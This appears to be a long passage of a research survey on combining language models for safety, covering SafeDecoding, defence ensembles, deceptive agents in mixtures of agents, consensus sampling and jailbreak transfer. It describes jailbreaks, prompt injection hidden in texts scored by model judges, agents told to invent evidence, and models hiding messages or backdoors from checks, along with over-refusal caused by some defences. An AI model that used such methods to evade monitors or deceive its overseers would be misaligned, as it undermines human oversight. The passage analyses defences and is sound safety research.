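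In *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), Xiong, Zhou and colleagues train a router model that picks one specialist model for each token and adds its own logits to the specialist's. They prove that picking alone can't reach the best possible result unless, at every step, some specialist is nearly right. Similarly, if every specialist would comply with a jailbreak, choosing between them can't produce a refusal, but adding the router's logits might. The paper's experiments cover mathematics, coding and following instructions, so they don't test this.

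### Strengthening the start of a refusal

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, built a two-model combination specifically to resist jailbreaks. They noticed that even when a jailbreak works, tokens that open a refusal are often still among the model's most probable ones. To raise those tokens' probabilities, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on refusals of 36 harmful requests. The two models then share control of the first two tokens of each answer:

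P(y | x) = P_original(y | x) + α [P_safer(y | x) − P_original(y | x)]

SafeDecoding applies the formula only to tokens that both models rank highly, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An α between 0 and 1 would give an ordinary weighted average, but Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which pushes the probabilities well past the safer model's. Suppose the original model would open with a refusal 10% of the time and the safer copy 30% of the time. The combination opens with a refusal with probability 0.1 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.7. After two tokens, the original model continues alone, so the defence added only 3% to 7% to the running time.

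The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | With SafeDecoding | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed templates | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Safety improved greatly, while scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell by only 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama-2. The safety gains also fit Qi and colleagues' finding that making a model start with a refusal usually keeps the rest of its answer harmless.

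However, the success rates come from matching refusal phrases, which favours this defence. SafeDecoding makes a refusal phrase likely at the start of the answer, and any answer containing one counts as safe even if it goes on to comply. Xu and colleagues call this rare, but they report that 31 of 250 answers (12%) refused and then complied. GPT-4's ratings of harm, from 1 to 5, support the main result better, since Vicuna's average with the defence was never above 1.44.

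The main experiments include no attack designed to get around the defence. An attacker who knew that only the first two tokens had extra protection could target the rest of the answer, which the original model generates alone. Xu and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, and suggest choosing α and the number of protected tokens at random.

### Refusing more or recognising harm better

SafeDecoding's general helpfulness scores don't show how it treats harmless requests that look dangerous. A defence can lower the attack success rate by making a model more likely to refuse everything, or by helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, call the first effect a safety shift and the second harmfulness discrimination.

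Safety shift and discrimination were both measured by asking a model whether it would refuse a request and recording the probability that it answered yes. In a safety shift, the average probability rises for both harmful and harmless requests. Better discrimination widens the gap between the two groups. Extra safety training and reminders to behave responsibly mostly caused a safety shift. Rewriting the request, for example by first analysing what the user intends, improved discrimination.

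Long and colleagues then combined defences on a single model, LLaVA-1.5, which takes images as well as text. The same choice between the two effects also arises in an ensemble. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version. The harmless requests in MOSSBench are ones that models tend to refuse by mistake.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
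|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Reminder | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Safety training | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Intention analysis | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Reminder + safety training | 56% | 93% | 61% | 72% |
| Image caption + intention analysis | 9% | 97% | 20% | 98% |
| Reminder + intention analysis | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |

Combining two defences that shift the model toward refusal blocked the largest number of harmful requests, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. Combining two defences that help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones kept it helpful but barely made it safer.

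Long and colleagues recommend combining one defence of each kind. This looks promising on easy requests such as those in MM-SafetyBench, where the combination was three times as successful as the reminder alone without being less helpful. Its benefit is unproven on difficult requests such as those in MOSSBench, where safety training alone refused about as many harmful requests and answered slightly more of the harmless ones.

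Testing the methods separately also predicted their combined effect poorly. On MM-SafetyBench, the reminder alone raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 6 percentage points and safety training alone raised it by 14, but together they raised it by 50. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar problem when they stacked seven safeguards.

### When models split words differently

Many ensembles in the safety experiments use models with the same vocabulary, which avoids mismatched tokens. In an example from Yun and colleagues, one model writes the name "Sofia" as two tokens, starting with "So", and another writes it as a single token. If the ensemble picks "So", the second model has to continue from a fragment it would not normally see there, and may produce a wrong character. All the models then continue from text containing that error, and such errors build up in a long answer.

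An ensemble that does well on short answers can still do worse than its individual models on longer ones. Yun and colleagues tested UniTE, a method that averages probabilities at every token, on Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B. When the models answered multiple-choice questions directly, the ensemble did about as well as the better model, scoring slightly higher on one test and slightly lower on another. On competition mathematics problems solved step by step, the models scored 72.4% and 74.8% alone, but the ensemble scored 59.6%.

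The SAFE method lets one model write several tokens at a time while the others check them. It combines probabilities only where the models disagree and the word boundaries match. This raised the mathematics score to 77.6%, and in some tests SAFE improved accuracy while combining probabilities for fewer than 1% of the tokens.

Mismatched vocabularies probably affect the quality of an ensemble's answers more than whether it refuses, because refusals usually begin in the first few tokens, before many errors can build up. But garbled text can still make an ensemble look safer than it is, as it can with merged models.

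### When one member is wrong

Adding a model to an ensemble can make the ensemble less accurate. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ensemble method UniTE scored 70.9% on a trivia test with the best two models and 64.9% with the best three. The best model alone scored 72.1%. Some of the drop came from matching tokens incorrectly between the models' vocabularies, and some came from models that were wrong.

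Their remedy, CoRE, gives less weight to probabilities far from the ensemble's average. One model acts as the main model, and for each of the others, CoRE multiplies the probability of every token by:

s = exp(−|Pᵢ − P_average| / σ)

The constant σ is 0.5 by default. CoRE also gives more weight to members that are confident and agree with the rest. With CoRE, the trivia score rose to 73.4% for two models and 73.6% for three. When the researchers scrambled 20% of the links between vocabularies, ordinary ensembles lost about 4 points on average, while CoRE lost 0.4. CoRE needs the members' token probabilities, so it can't use models that provide only text.

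CoRE's tests cover accuracy and random errors, and its token rule could make an ensemble less safe against jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak fools two of three models, so that their chances of refusing are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A plain average refuses with probability 0.37. If the main model is one of the two that comply, and the three models' overall weights are equal, CoRE multiplies the third model's 0.9 by 0.34 because it is so far from the average, and the ensemble's chance of refusing falls to 0.24. Giving more weight to models that agree helps when most of them are right, but it makes refusal less likely when a jailbreak fools most of them.

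## Can an ensemble stay safe when some of its members are unsafe?

An ensemble with some unsafe members can stay safe if it has enough safe members that tend to give similar answers. Researchers have proved this for consensus sampling, a method that returns an answer only if several models could plausibly have written it. The proof is useful only for prompts on which enough members remain safe, and too few do when a jailbreak works on most members.

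### One deceptive agent among seven

A single bad member can do a lot of damage to an undefended ensemble. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* tested this on a mixture of agents, the layered system in which models rewrite each other's answers. The system had three models in the first layer, three in the second and an aggregator that wrote the final answer.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the mixture had a win rate of 49.2%, compared with 38.1% for its aggregator, Llama-3.1-70B, alone. The researchers then told one model in the second layer to argue for the opposite conclusion and invent evidence if necessary. The win rate fell to 37.9%, so one deceptive agent out of seven eliminated the mixture's advantage. In a similar set-up with three deceptive agents in that layer, the win rate was 24.7%.

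The damage was greater in a reading test, where the system answered multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator, Mixtral-8x22B, could not see the passage, and each of the other agents saw only part of it. Accuracy was 92.8% with honest agents and 44.3% with one deceptive agent, not far above the 37.9% that the aggregator scored without help. The honest agents had the correct answers in their instructions, so the test measures how well a mixture relays correct answers more than how well it understands the passages.

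When every agent had the whole passage, one deceptive agent did less harm, especially with a larger aggregator. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 71.8% with an 8-billion-parameter aggregator and from 99.0% to 91.8% with a 405-billion-parameter one. On AlpacaEval, however, scores fell about as much with larger aggregators as with smaller ones.

An aggregator that receives output from only one agent cannot check that output against any others. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), five aggregators were wrong 94.7% to 98.0% of the time when an attacker had corrupted their only agent, and never when that agent was honest.

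These experiments measure misleading answers from one corrupted member, not jailbreaks, which reach every member through the prompt.

### Filtering out the minority

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* also evaluates four defences. The most successful defence on the reading test converts each second-layer answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then sorts the embeddings into two clusters and passes only the answers in the larger cluster to the aggregator. This raised accuracy from 44% to 82% and the AlpacaEval win rate to 50.2%, slightly above the rate with no deceptive agent.

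Another version uses more compute because the aggregator first answers several times from different subsets of the second-layer answers. It did about as well, at 80% and 50.1%. A simple majority vote over those repeated answers reached only 61% on the reading test. Telling the aggregator which cluster each answer belonged to and letting it decide gave 55%.

With three agents in the second layer, clustering usually removes the one that disagrees with the other two. This helps when that agent is deceptive, but if a jailbreak made two agents comply and the third refused, the same filter would probably discard the refusal.

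Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, found that malicious agents could defeat existing rules for combining answers, in some cases every time. Their own rule, SecMAS, scores each answer by how similar its embedding is to those of a sufficiently large group of other answers, then returns the highest-scoring answer. They prove that when most agents are honest, the chosen answer has at least a certain similarity to the correct one. SecMAS withstood all the attacks they tried, including some adapted to it. But two answers can have very similar embeddings and still differ in something important, such as the dose of a drug.

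If most members are corrupted, relying on agreement makes errors more likely. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proposes that models take turns extending one unfinished answer, so that a minority can add corrections before the answer is complete. Turn-taking could make jailbreaks more effective, however, because once one member starts to comply, the others have to continue from a compliant opening, and Qi and colleagues found that aligned models are bad at recovering from one.

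### How consensus sampling works

All the methods above judge the text of an answer, but some harmful outputs look harmless. A model could hide a message in an ordinary picture or a security flaw in a long program, and in some cases nobody can detect this from the output alone, even in principle. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares the probabilities that different models give to the same output. A model that hides a message gives that output a much higher probability than safe models do.

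The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The procedure for each prompt is:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a complete answer, y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have written exactly y. For a language model, this is the product of its probabilities for each token.
3. Accept y with the probability given below, and return it if accepted.
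4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, return nothing.

The acceptance probability is:

accept(y) = (mean of the s smallest probabilities for y) / (mean of all k probabilities for y)

If all the models give y the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the system always accepts y. If only one model would have written y and s is less than k, the s smallest probabilities are close to zero and the system almost always rejects y, whether it is brilliant or malicious. Kalai and colleagues accept the loss of brilliant answers because the only model that could write one might also be the unsafe one.

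The operator needs access to each model's probabilities as well as its text, which rules out many commercial services. The procedure doesn't require a definition of harm or a judge to read the answers.

### Why the risk has a limit

Let U be any set of unsafe answers, and let a model's risk be its probability of giving an answer in U to the prompt in question. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

risk of the ensemble ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

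The proof starts with a single round. The chance of drawing y is the mean of all k probabilities, because the system picks a model at random. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels that mean:

chance of returning y in one round = mean of the s smallest probabilities for y

The mean of the s smallest probabilities for y is at most the mean of the s safest models' probabilities for y. Adding this up over all the answers in U shows that the chance of returning an unsafe answer in one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds, the total chance is at most R times that average.

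Kalai and colleagues also note that the procedure gives the same results as drawing R answers from the s safe models alone, then letting a rule that depends on all the models pick one answer or none. With R = 5, the unsafe members can affect only which of six outcomes occurs. This limits hidden information to at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.6 here, which is far too little for a password.

The limit is useful only when the safe models' risk is very small. If each safe model would answer a harmful request one time in five, then with R = 5 the limit is 100%. Kalai and colleagues consider the method best suited to dangers such as deliberately planted flaws, which a safe model should almost never produce.

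### A worked example

Suppose three models can give only three answers to a harmful request. Answers a and b are two wordings of a refusal, and u is unsafe. The third model always gives u. The operator sets s = 2 and R = 5.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of all three | Mean of two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.250 | 68% |
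| b | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.195 | 66% |
| u | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.340 | 0.010 | 3% |

A plain mixture, which picks a model at random and returns its answer, returns an unsafe answer 34% of the time. Consensus sampling draws unsafe answers just as often but nearly always rejects them.

The means of the two smallest probabilities add up to 0.455, which is the chance that a round produces an accepted answer. All five rounds fail with probability (1 − 0.455)⁵, so the system returns nothing 4.8% of the time. Of the answers it returns, 0.010/0.455, or about 2.2%, are unsafe. The system therefore gives an unsafe answer to 2.1% of all requests, which is within the theoretical limit of 5 × 0.01, or 5%.

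Now suppose the user adds a jailbreak that makes the first model behave exactly like the third. Two of the three models then give the refusals, a and b, a probability of zero, so the two smallest probabilities for each are zero and the system can no longer return a refusal. For u, the two smallest probabilities are 0.01 and 1, with a mean of 0.505. The system returns u 97% of the time and nothing 3% of the time.

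This is worse than the plain mixture, which would be unsafe 67% of the time. Consensus sampling suppresses whatever the minority does, and here the minority is the one model that still refuses. The theorem still holds, but its limit of 5 × 0.505 is useless because it exceeds 100%.

A more cautious operator could set s = 1, which assumes only that at least one model is safe. The acceptance rule then uses the smallest of the three probabilities. The full results are:

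| Rule | Unsafe, no jailbreak | No answer, no jailbreak | Unsafe, with jailbreak | No answer, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 34% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, s = 2 | 2.1% | 4.8% | 97% | 3.0% |
| Consensus sampling, s = 1 | 4.9% | 95% | 4.9% | 95% |

With s = 1, the jailbreak makes no difference, but the system is almost useless with or without it. The third model blocks both refusals by giving them a probability of zero, so the only answer the system ever returns in this example is the unsafe one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a single adversary can force the system to abstain when s = 1.

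Without a jailbreak, s = 1 is also less safe than s = 2, although it makes a weaker assumption. Both have a 1% chance of returning u in a given round, but with s = 2 the system usually returns a refusal in an early round and stops, which leaves fewer chances to return u.

The theorem covers one call at a time, and Kalai and colleagues warn that risk can accumulate over repeated calls. At a 4.9% risk per call, 50 calls would give a 92% chance of at least one unsafe answer.

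### Backdoors and jailbreaks

Kalai and colleagues think consensus sampling may be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and later triggers with a particular prompt. To get past consensus sampling, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, which is at least three when there are five models and s = 3. This would be difficult if separate organisations had trained the models.

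Jailbreaks require no access to the models' training, and some work on many models. Kalai and colleagues conclude that consensus sampling would need members with better safety training before it could stop jailbreaks. The number of safe members therefore depends on the prompt. Three models may all be safe on ordinary prompts, while only one is safe on a particular jailbreak. The operator has to choose s, the number of members assumed to be safe, without knowing which prompts will arrive.

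### Overlap and abstention

How often the system returns nothing depends on how much the safe models agree. Kalai and colleagues measure this by their overlap, the probability that their output distributions have in common:

overlap = Σ (smallest probability that any safe model gives y), summed over all answers y

Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never give the same answer have an overlap of 0. If more than half the models are safe, then:

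chance of no answer ≤ (1 − overlap/s)ᴿ

In the example without a jailbreak, the two safe models overlap by 0.50 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.90. The limit is 0.55⁵, or 5.0%, close to the actual 4.8%. For larger ensembles, Kalai and colleagues prove a somewhat better limit that requires only k − s + 1 of the safe models to overlap well.

The operator can reduce abstention by raising R, the number of rounds allowed, but this also raises the limit on risk. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the ensemble could abstain up to 59% of the time with five rounds. Getting that limit below 5% would take 29 rounds, and the limit on risk would then be 29 times the safe models' average risk.

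For long texts, overlap can be far lower than 0.2. Suppose two equally safe models make a series of choices between two interchangeable phrases, and one picks the first phrase 60% of the time while the other picks the second 60% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for one choice but less than 0.00004 for 500 independent choices. The system would reject almost every answer, although the models differ only in style.

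Real models may do better than this, because they tend to continue in the style of the text so far. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2023) that found low overlap even between language models trained by the same method. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation of their approach.

The problem is smaller for answers with little room for variation, such as yes or no, a chemical formula or the name of a person. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest relying on a small model that is unlikely to hide anything. Larger models could give it short hints or check its finished work, so the final text would always come from roughly the same distribution. They have not tested this idea.

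They also suggest multiplying the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. This makes the ensemble abstain less often but raises the limit on risk by the same factor. They argue that the true risk may be much lower than the limit, because an attacker who doesn't know the safe models' probabilities would struggle to imitate them. That argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on most of the members doesn't require imitation.

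### Tests on images and on language models

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 short image prompts, such as a lighthouse in a storm. All three sources used the image model Janus-Pro-7B, but one hid a made-up credit card number in each picture. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of that source's pictures, which looked normal. With s = 2, the results were:

| Method | No picture returned | Picture with hidden number |
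|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The conditions were also very favourable. The two honest sources were the same model with the same settings, so their overlap was 1, and the dishonest source was easy to identify because it gave its own picture a probability of 1. Theory predicts abstention rates of about 50%, 25%, 13% and 6% in these conditions, and the results are consistent with that. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, and it provides no evidence about overlap between different models.

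Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, ran a more realistic test with language models. They combined fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in groups of four. They trained all the copies to classify what a user wants from a voice assistant, but also trained some on bad medical advice and others on good advice for the same questions. On their own, the copies trained on bad advice gave harmful medical advice 49% to 58% of the time, and the others did so 3% to 6% of the time.

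With s = 1 and 20 rounds, consensus sampling returned 326 of 360 classifications, which are short and follow a strict format. On open medical questions, it returned only 2 of 80 answers when one of the four copies was bad, and 1 of 80 when two or three were. None of these answers was harmful, but a system that answers so few questions has little practical use.

With s = 3 and one bad copy in four, the system returned all 360 classifications and 78 of the 80 medical answers, one of which was harmful. This is much better than the theorem guarantees. The three good copies gave harmful advice about 4% of the time on average, so with 20 rounds the theorem limits the risk only to about 83%.

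Two features of the experiment helped. The good copies probably overlapped much more than models from different companies would, because they shared a base model and training data and differed only in the random choices made during training. The researchers also knew that three of the four copies were good and set s accordingly. They do not report what happens with s = 3 when two or three copies are bad.

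### Checking agreement at every token

Narang and colleagues developed rules that check whether the models agree on each token instead of waiting for a complete answer. When the models disagree about a token, the system can choose another and continue, so it rarely abstains.

The simplest rule gives each token the lowest probability that any member gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A quorum rule is less strict. With a quorum of three out of four members, each token gets its third-highest probability, so it needs support from at least three members.

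A third rule compares each member's token probabilities with those of the base model they all came from. It applies the smallest increase if every member raised a token's probability, and the smallest decrease if every member lowered it. Otherwise, it uses the base model's probability. It then rescales the results as before.

The table gives the share of 80 medical requests that got harmful advice. For comparison, it includes a merge that averages the four copies' weight changes.

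| Method | One bad copy in four | Two bad copies | Three bad copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged weights | 6% | 24% | 36% |
| Quorum of three | 1% | 16% | 45% |
| Lowest probability | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Comparison with the base model | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Consensus sampling, s = 1 | 0% (2 answers) | 0% (1 answer) | 0% (1 answer) |

Merging and the quorum both got much worse as bad copies were added. With three bad copies, the quorum gave no protection, because those three could satisfy it by themselves. Comparison with the base model worked well throughout, because one good copy is enough to block a change that the other three learned. All the methods in the table that always return an answer kept the useful skill, classifying 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model.

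The three-model example shows why the lowest-probability rule can fail. The third model gives both refusals, a and b, a probability of zero, so the lowest probabilities for a, b and u are 0, 0 and 0.01. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the harmful answer, u, a probability of 100%. Consensus sampling with s = 1 starts from the same three numbers but nearly always abstains. A rule that must return an answer can return a harmful one even when the models barely agree on it.

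In this example, comparison with the base model would give u a probability of about 1% if the base model gave it about 1%. This shows how much the rule relies on the base model being safe. In the medical experiment, the base model gave harmful advice in only one of 80 answers, so returning to it was a good choice. If a jailbreak works on the base model, the rule could return to a harmful answer. Narang and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

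They used the combined outputs mainly to train a single new model, which takes no more computation to run than one copy. These new models gave harmful medical advice 2.5% to 5.0% of the time and kept the classification skill. This is a promising alternative to merging for a developer who wants a single model and suspects that one of the contributing models may be unsafe, although it takes much more computation to prepare.

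The approach may also work with larger models. Narang and colleagues gave two copies of Kimi K2.6, a commercial model, different instructions, each to favour a certain animal. Alone, the copies named their animal 34 to 41 percentage points more often than the model normally does. Comparison with the base model reduced the excess to 1.5 points. Favouring an animal is a mild and harmless preference, so the result provides little evidence about resistance to a determined attacker.

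Narang and colleagues point out that agreement measures support, not correctness. One attacker could pose as several independent contributors and supply the necessary agreement. They have not tested the rule against contributors who know it and adapt their data to it.

### Can an ensemble avoid abstaining?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It starts like consensus sampling but keeps the rejected answers. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists up to s rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities given by the n models, then returns the answer with the largest total.

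The researchers simulated groups of models. They built the safe models' probabilities from two Qwen chat models and a Qwen safety classifier, run on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, then altered those probabilities to represent unsafe models. The table gives their averages, and its last column is the remainder, which the researchers do not report separately.

| Situation | Method | Answer from a safe model | No answer | Answer from an unsafe model |
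|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Fewer than half unsafe | Reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable version | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

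Most of the rise in the "safe rate" from 20.4% to 82.9% is a gain in usefulness, because the measure counts an abstention as a failure. The researchers present it as a large gain in safety, but the reliable version returned answers from unsafe models about twice as often as consensus sampling did, both with an unsafe minority and with collusion. If abstaining is better than giving a harmful answer, consensus sampling did better in all three situations.

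When a minority of the models were unsafe, 83% of the answers that the reliable version returned came from safe models, compared with 72% for consensus sampling. When the unsafe models colluded, the figures were 68% and 9%. This suggests that the final selection step has some value beyond filling in missing answers.

The measure also records only which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was harmful. If a jailbreak made a safe model comply, its harmful answer would still count as safe. So although the requests come from jailbreak benchmarks, the experiments test resistance to corrupted members rather than to jailbreaks.

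Removing abstention also weakens the guarantee. Let Z be the chance that a single round of consensus sampling accepts an answer, which was 0.455 in the three-model example. Let ρ be the chance that the final selection step returns something unsafe. The researchers prove that:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

The researchers argue that the last term is negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow, but this holds only if R is much larger than 1/Z. When the models hardly overlap, Z is close to zero and the last term is close to ρ, which they do not usefully bound. If Z is 0.001 and R is 9, one of the settings in their experiments, the final step decides 99% of answers. Raising R to about 3,000 would reduce that share to 5%, but the first term would be about 3,000 times the safe models' average risk.

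The guarantee therefore does not hold when overlap is close to zero, as it usually is for long texts from different models. Ordinary consensus sampling keeps its guarantee in that case by rarely returning any text.

Even with good overlap, the final step adds some risk because it favours answers that get very high probabilities from a few models. In the three-model example without a jailbreak, it would answer the 4.8% of requests that would otherwise get no answer, and raise the unsafe rate from 2.1% to about 4% or 5%, depending on how it treats repeated candidates. A bad model that always writes the same text gives that text a probability of 1, while an honest model spreads its probability over a huge number of possible texts, so the bad model's answer will usually win if it reaches the shortlist.

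## Do different models fail on the same adversarial prompts?

An ensemble can block a jailbreak only if enough of its members still refuse, and consensus sampling has the same requirement. Developers often hope to meet it by combining models from different companies. On ordinary tasks, separately trained models share more failures than expected by chance. There is less evidence on attacks, and it is more mixed. Few researchers have tested attacks that target all members at once.

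### How much a second model adds

Suppose a system gives a harmful answer only if both of its members fail on the same prompt. If they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two ensemble members fails on 20% of prompts and the failures are independent, both fail on 4%. If the failures have a correlation of 0.6, both fail on 13.6%. The second member still lowers the failure rate from 20%, but by much less than it would if the failures were independent.

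Dividing the result by p₁ gives a transfer rate, the share of prompts defeating the first member that also defeat the second. In this example it is 68%, compared with 20% if failures were independent. We can therefore learn little about shared weaknesses from a transfer rate without comparing it with the second model's overall failure rate.

A moderate correlation can also mislead when one member is much stronger than the other. If the members fail on 20% and 50% of prompts and the correlation is 0.5, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 20%. Every prompt that defeats the stronger member therefore also defeats the weaker one, so the weaker member adds no protection.

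The formula applies to ensembles that refuse a prompt if any one model refuses it. A majority vote among three models is easier to defeat, because the attacker needs only two of them to fail.

### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

The 2023 paper that introduced AdvBench showed that adding a single string of text to prompts could jailbreak several models, including commercial ones whose weights the researchers could not see. Tan and colleagues' more recent attack also often worked on models from a different base. Those models would probably have refused without the attack, because merges of the same bases answered almost no harmful requests when no attack was used.

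Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured transfer for a related threat, prompt injection. They used language models as judges of other texts and hid instructions to the judge in the text under review. An attack succeeded if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or reversed its verdict. The open judges were two Gemma 3 models and a small Llama, and the commercial ones were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The table compares attacks made directly on a judge with attacks that had already worked on an open judge and that the researchers then tried on another:

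| Attack | Open judges, direct | Open judges, transferred | Commercial judges, direct | Commercial judges, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 61.4% | 62.6% | 31.1% | 28.7% |
| Word flooding | 50.6% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| Misleading context | 61.0% | 61.0% | 39.9% | 32.5% |
| Adaptive search | 68.1% | 58.3% | 44.3% | 35.2% |

Maloyan and Namiot conclude from the high transfer rates that the attacks exploit weaknesses the models share. The open judges were all weak against this kind of attack. But for the three fixed attacks, an attempt that fooled one open judge was no more likely to fool another. This is consistent with the judges failing independently, which would leave an ensemble some protection. The adaptive search did about ten points worse when moved to another open judge, presumably because part of what it had found was specific to the first.

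How well a jailbreak transfers also depends on how the attacker developed it. A prompt developed against one model can exploit that model's peculiarities, which may be why GCG prompts often fail even on fine-tuned copies of the model they came from. A prompt developed against several models has to work on all of them, and an attacker who knows which models are in an ensemble could develop one against those same models.

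Some current models share few failures with others because they rarely fail. Timm and colleagues, for example, found no broadly effective jailbreak against two commercial products. An ensemble with one very robust member could be safe if that member's refusal were enough to make the whole ensemble refuse, but the developer could also use that model alone.

### Three ways to measure shared failure

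Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "failing together" can mean three things, each of which needs its own test:

- Whether the same requests can be made to succeed. The attacker develops a new prompt for each member, and the researcher compares which requests got through.
- Whether the same prompt defeats both members. The joint-failure formula describes this case.
- What an attacker achieves against the whole system, when the search has to get past every member at once.

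Comparing models by the requests they fail on can give a very different result from comparing them by the prompts they fail on. In Tan and colleagues' GCG tests, the base models and their fine-tuned copies would look almost equally vulnerable if compared by request, but most prompts that worked on a base model failed on its copies.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three for seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests. The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The others were two filters on the prompt's wording, two probes that read Vicuna's internal state, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a vote over altered copies of the prompt. The main attack was a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters its most successful prompts. It adapted to each safeguard and, in the third test,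 to the whole stack.

In the first test, the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. For comparison, two runs of the same attack on unprotected Vicuna had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded that by more than 0.03, which is well within the margin of error. Much of the correlation arose because some requests are easy to get answered whatever the safeguard. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against unprotected Vicuna reduced the pairs' average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17.

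The second test gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, all produced by the attack. Four of the seven safeguards let Vicuna's own answer through almost every time. Two of these four blocked nothing, so the correlation between them was 1. This correlation reflects only that neither did anything against this attack, but a researcher who left out the unprotected model could easily mistake it for evidence of a shared blind spot.

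The third test matters most to developers. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded. The prediction is the share on which every member failed when attacked separately.

| Combination | Predicted | Attacked as a whole | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both wording filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
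| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One probe and the system prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| One wording filter and the vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack did better than its strongest member, but the improvement was less than half of what the separate tests had predicted. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is harder to jailbreak, the same six members let through 6.3% of requests, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

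The guard model provided nearly all of the full stack's protection, but how well it worked depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried an attack in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, much as PAIR does. This attack succeeded against the guard model on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the genetic search, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. Testing with the genetic search alone would therefore have made the guard model look far more dependable than it was. The genetic search added suspicious framing around a request, which the guard model detected, while the rewriting attack reworded the request itself until it seemed harmless.

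These were safeguards around a single model, so the numbers don't carry over to ensembles of whole models. Vicuna wrote every answer, and a safeguard that did nothing passed on Vicuna's failure. In an ensemble, each member has its own alignment training and can refuse on its own. Some safeguards also changed the prompt before the next one received it. Models that answer separately don't change each other's input, but models that average their token probabilities do, because they all continue from the same text.

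The method carries over. Two models may appear to share a weakness only because some requests are easy to get answered, so researchers need to compare the correlation between the two models' failures with the correlation between two attacks' successes on one model. Replaying known prompts is also not enough, because an attacker could search for new ones that defeat every model in the ensemble.

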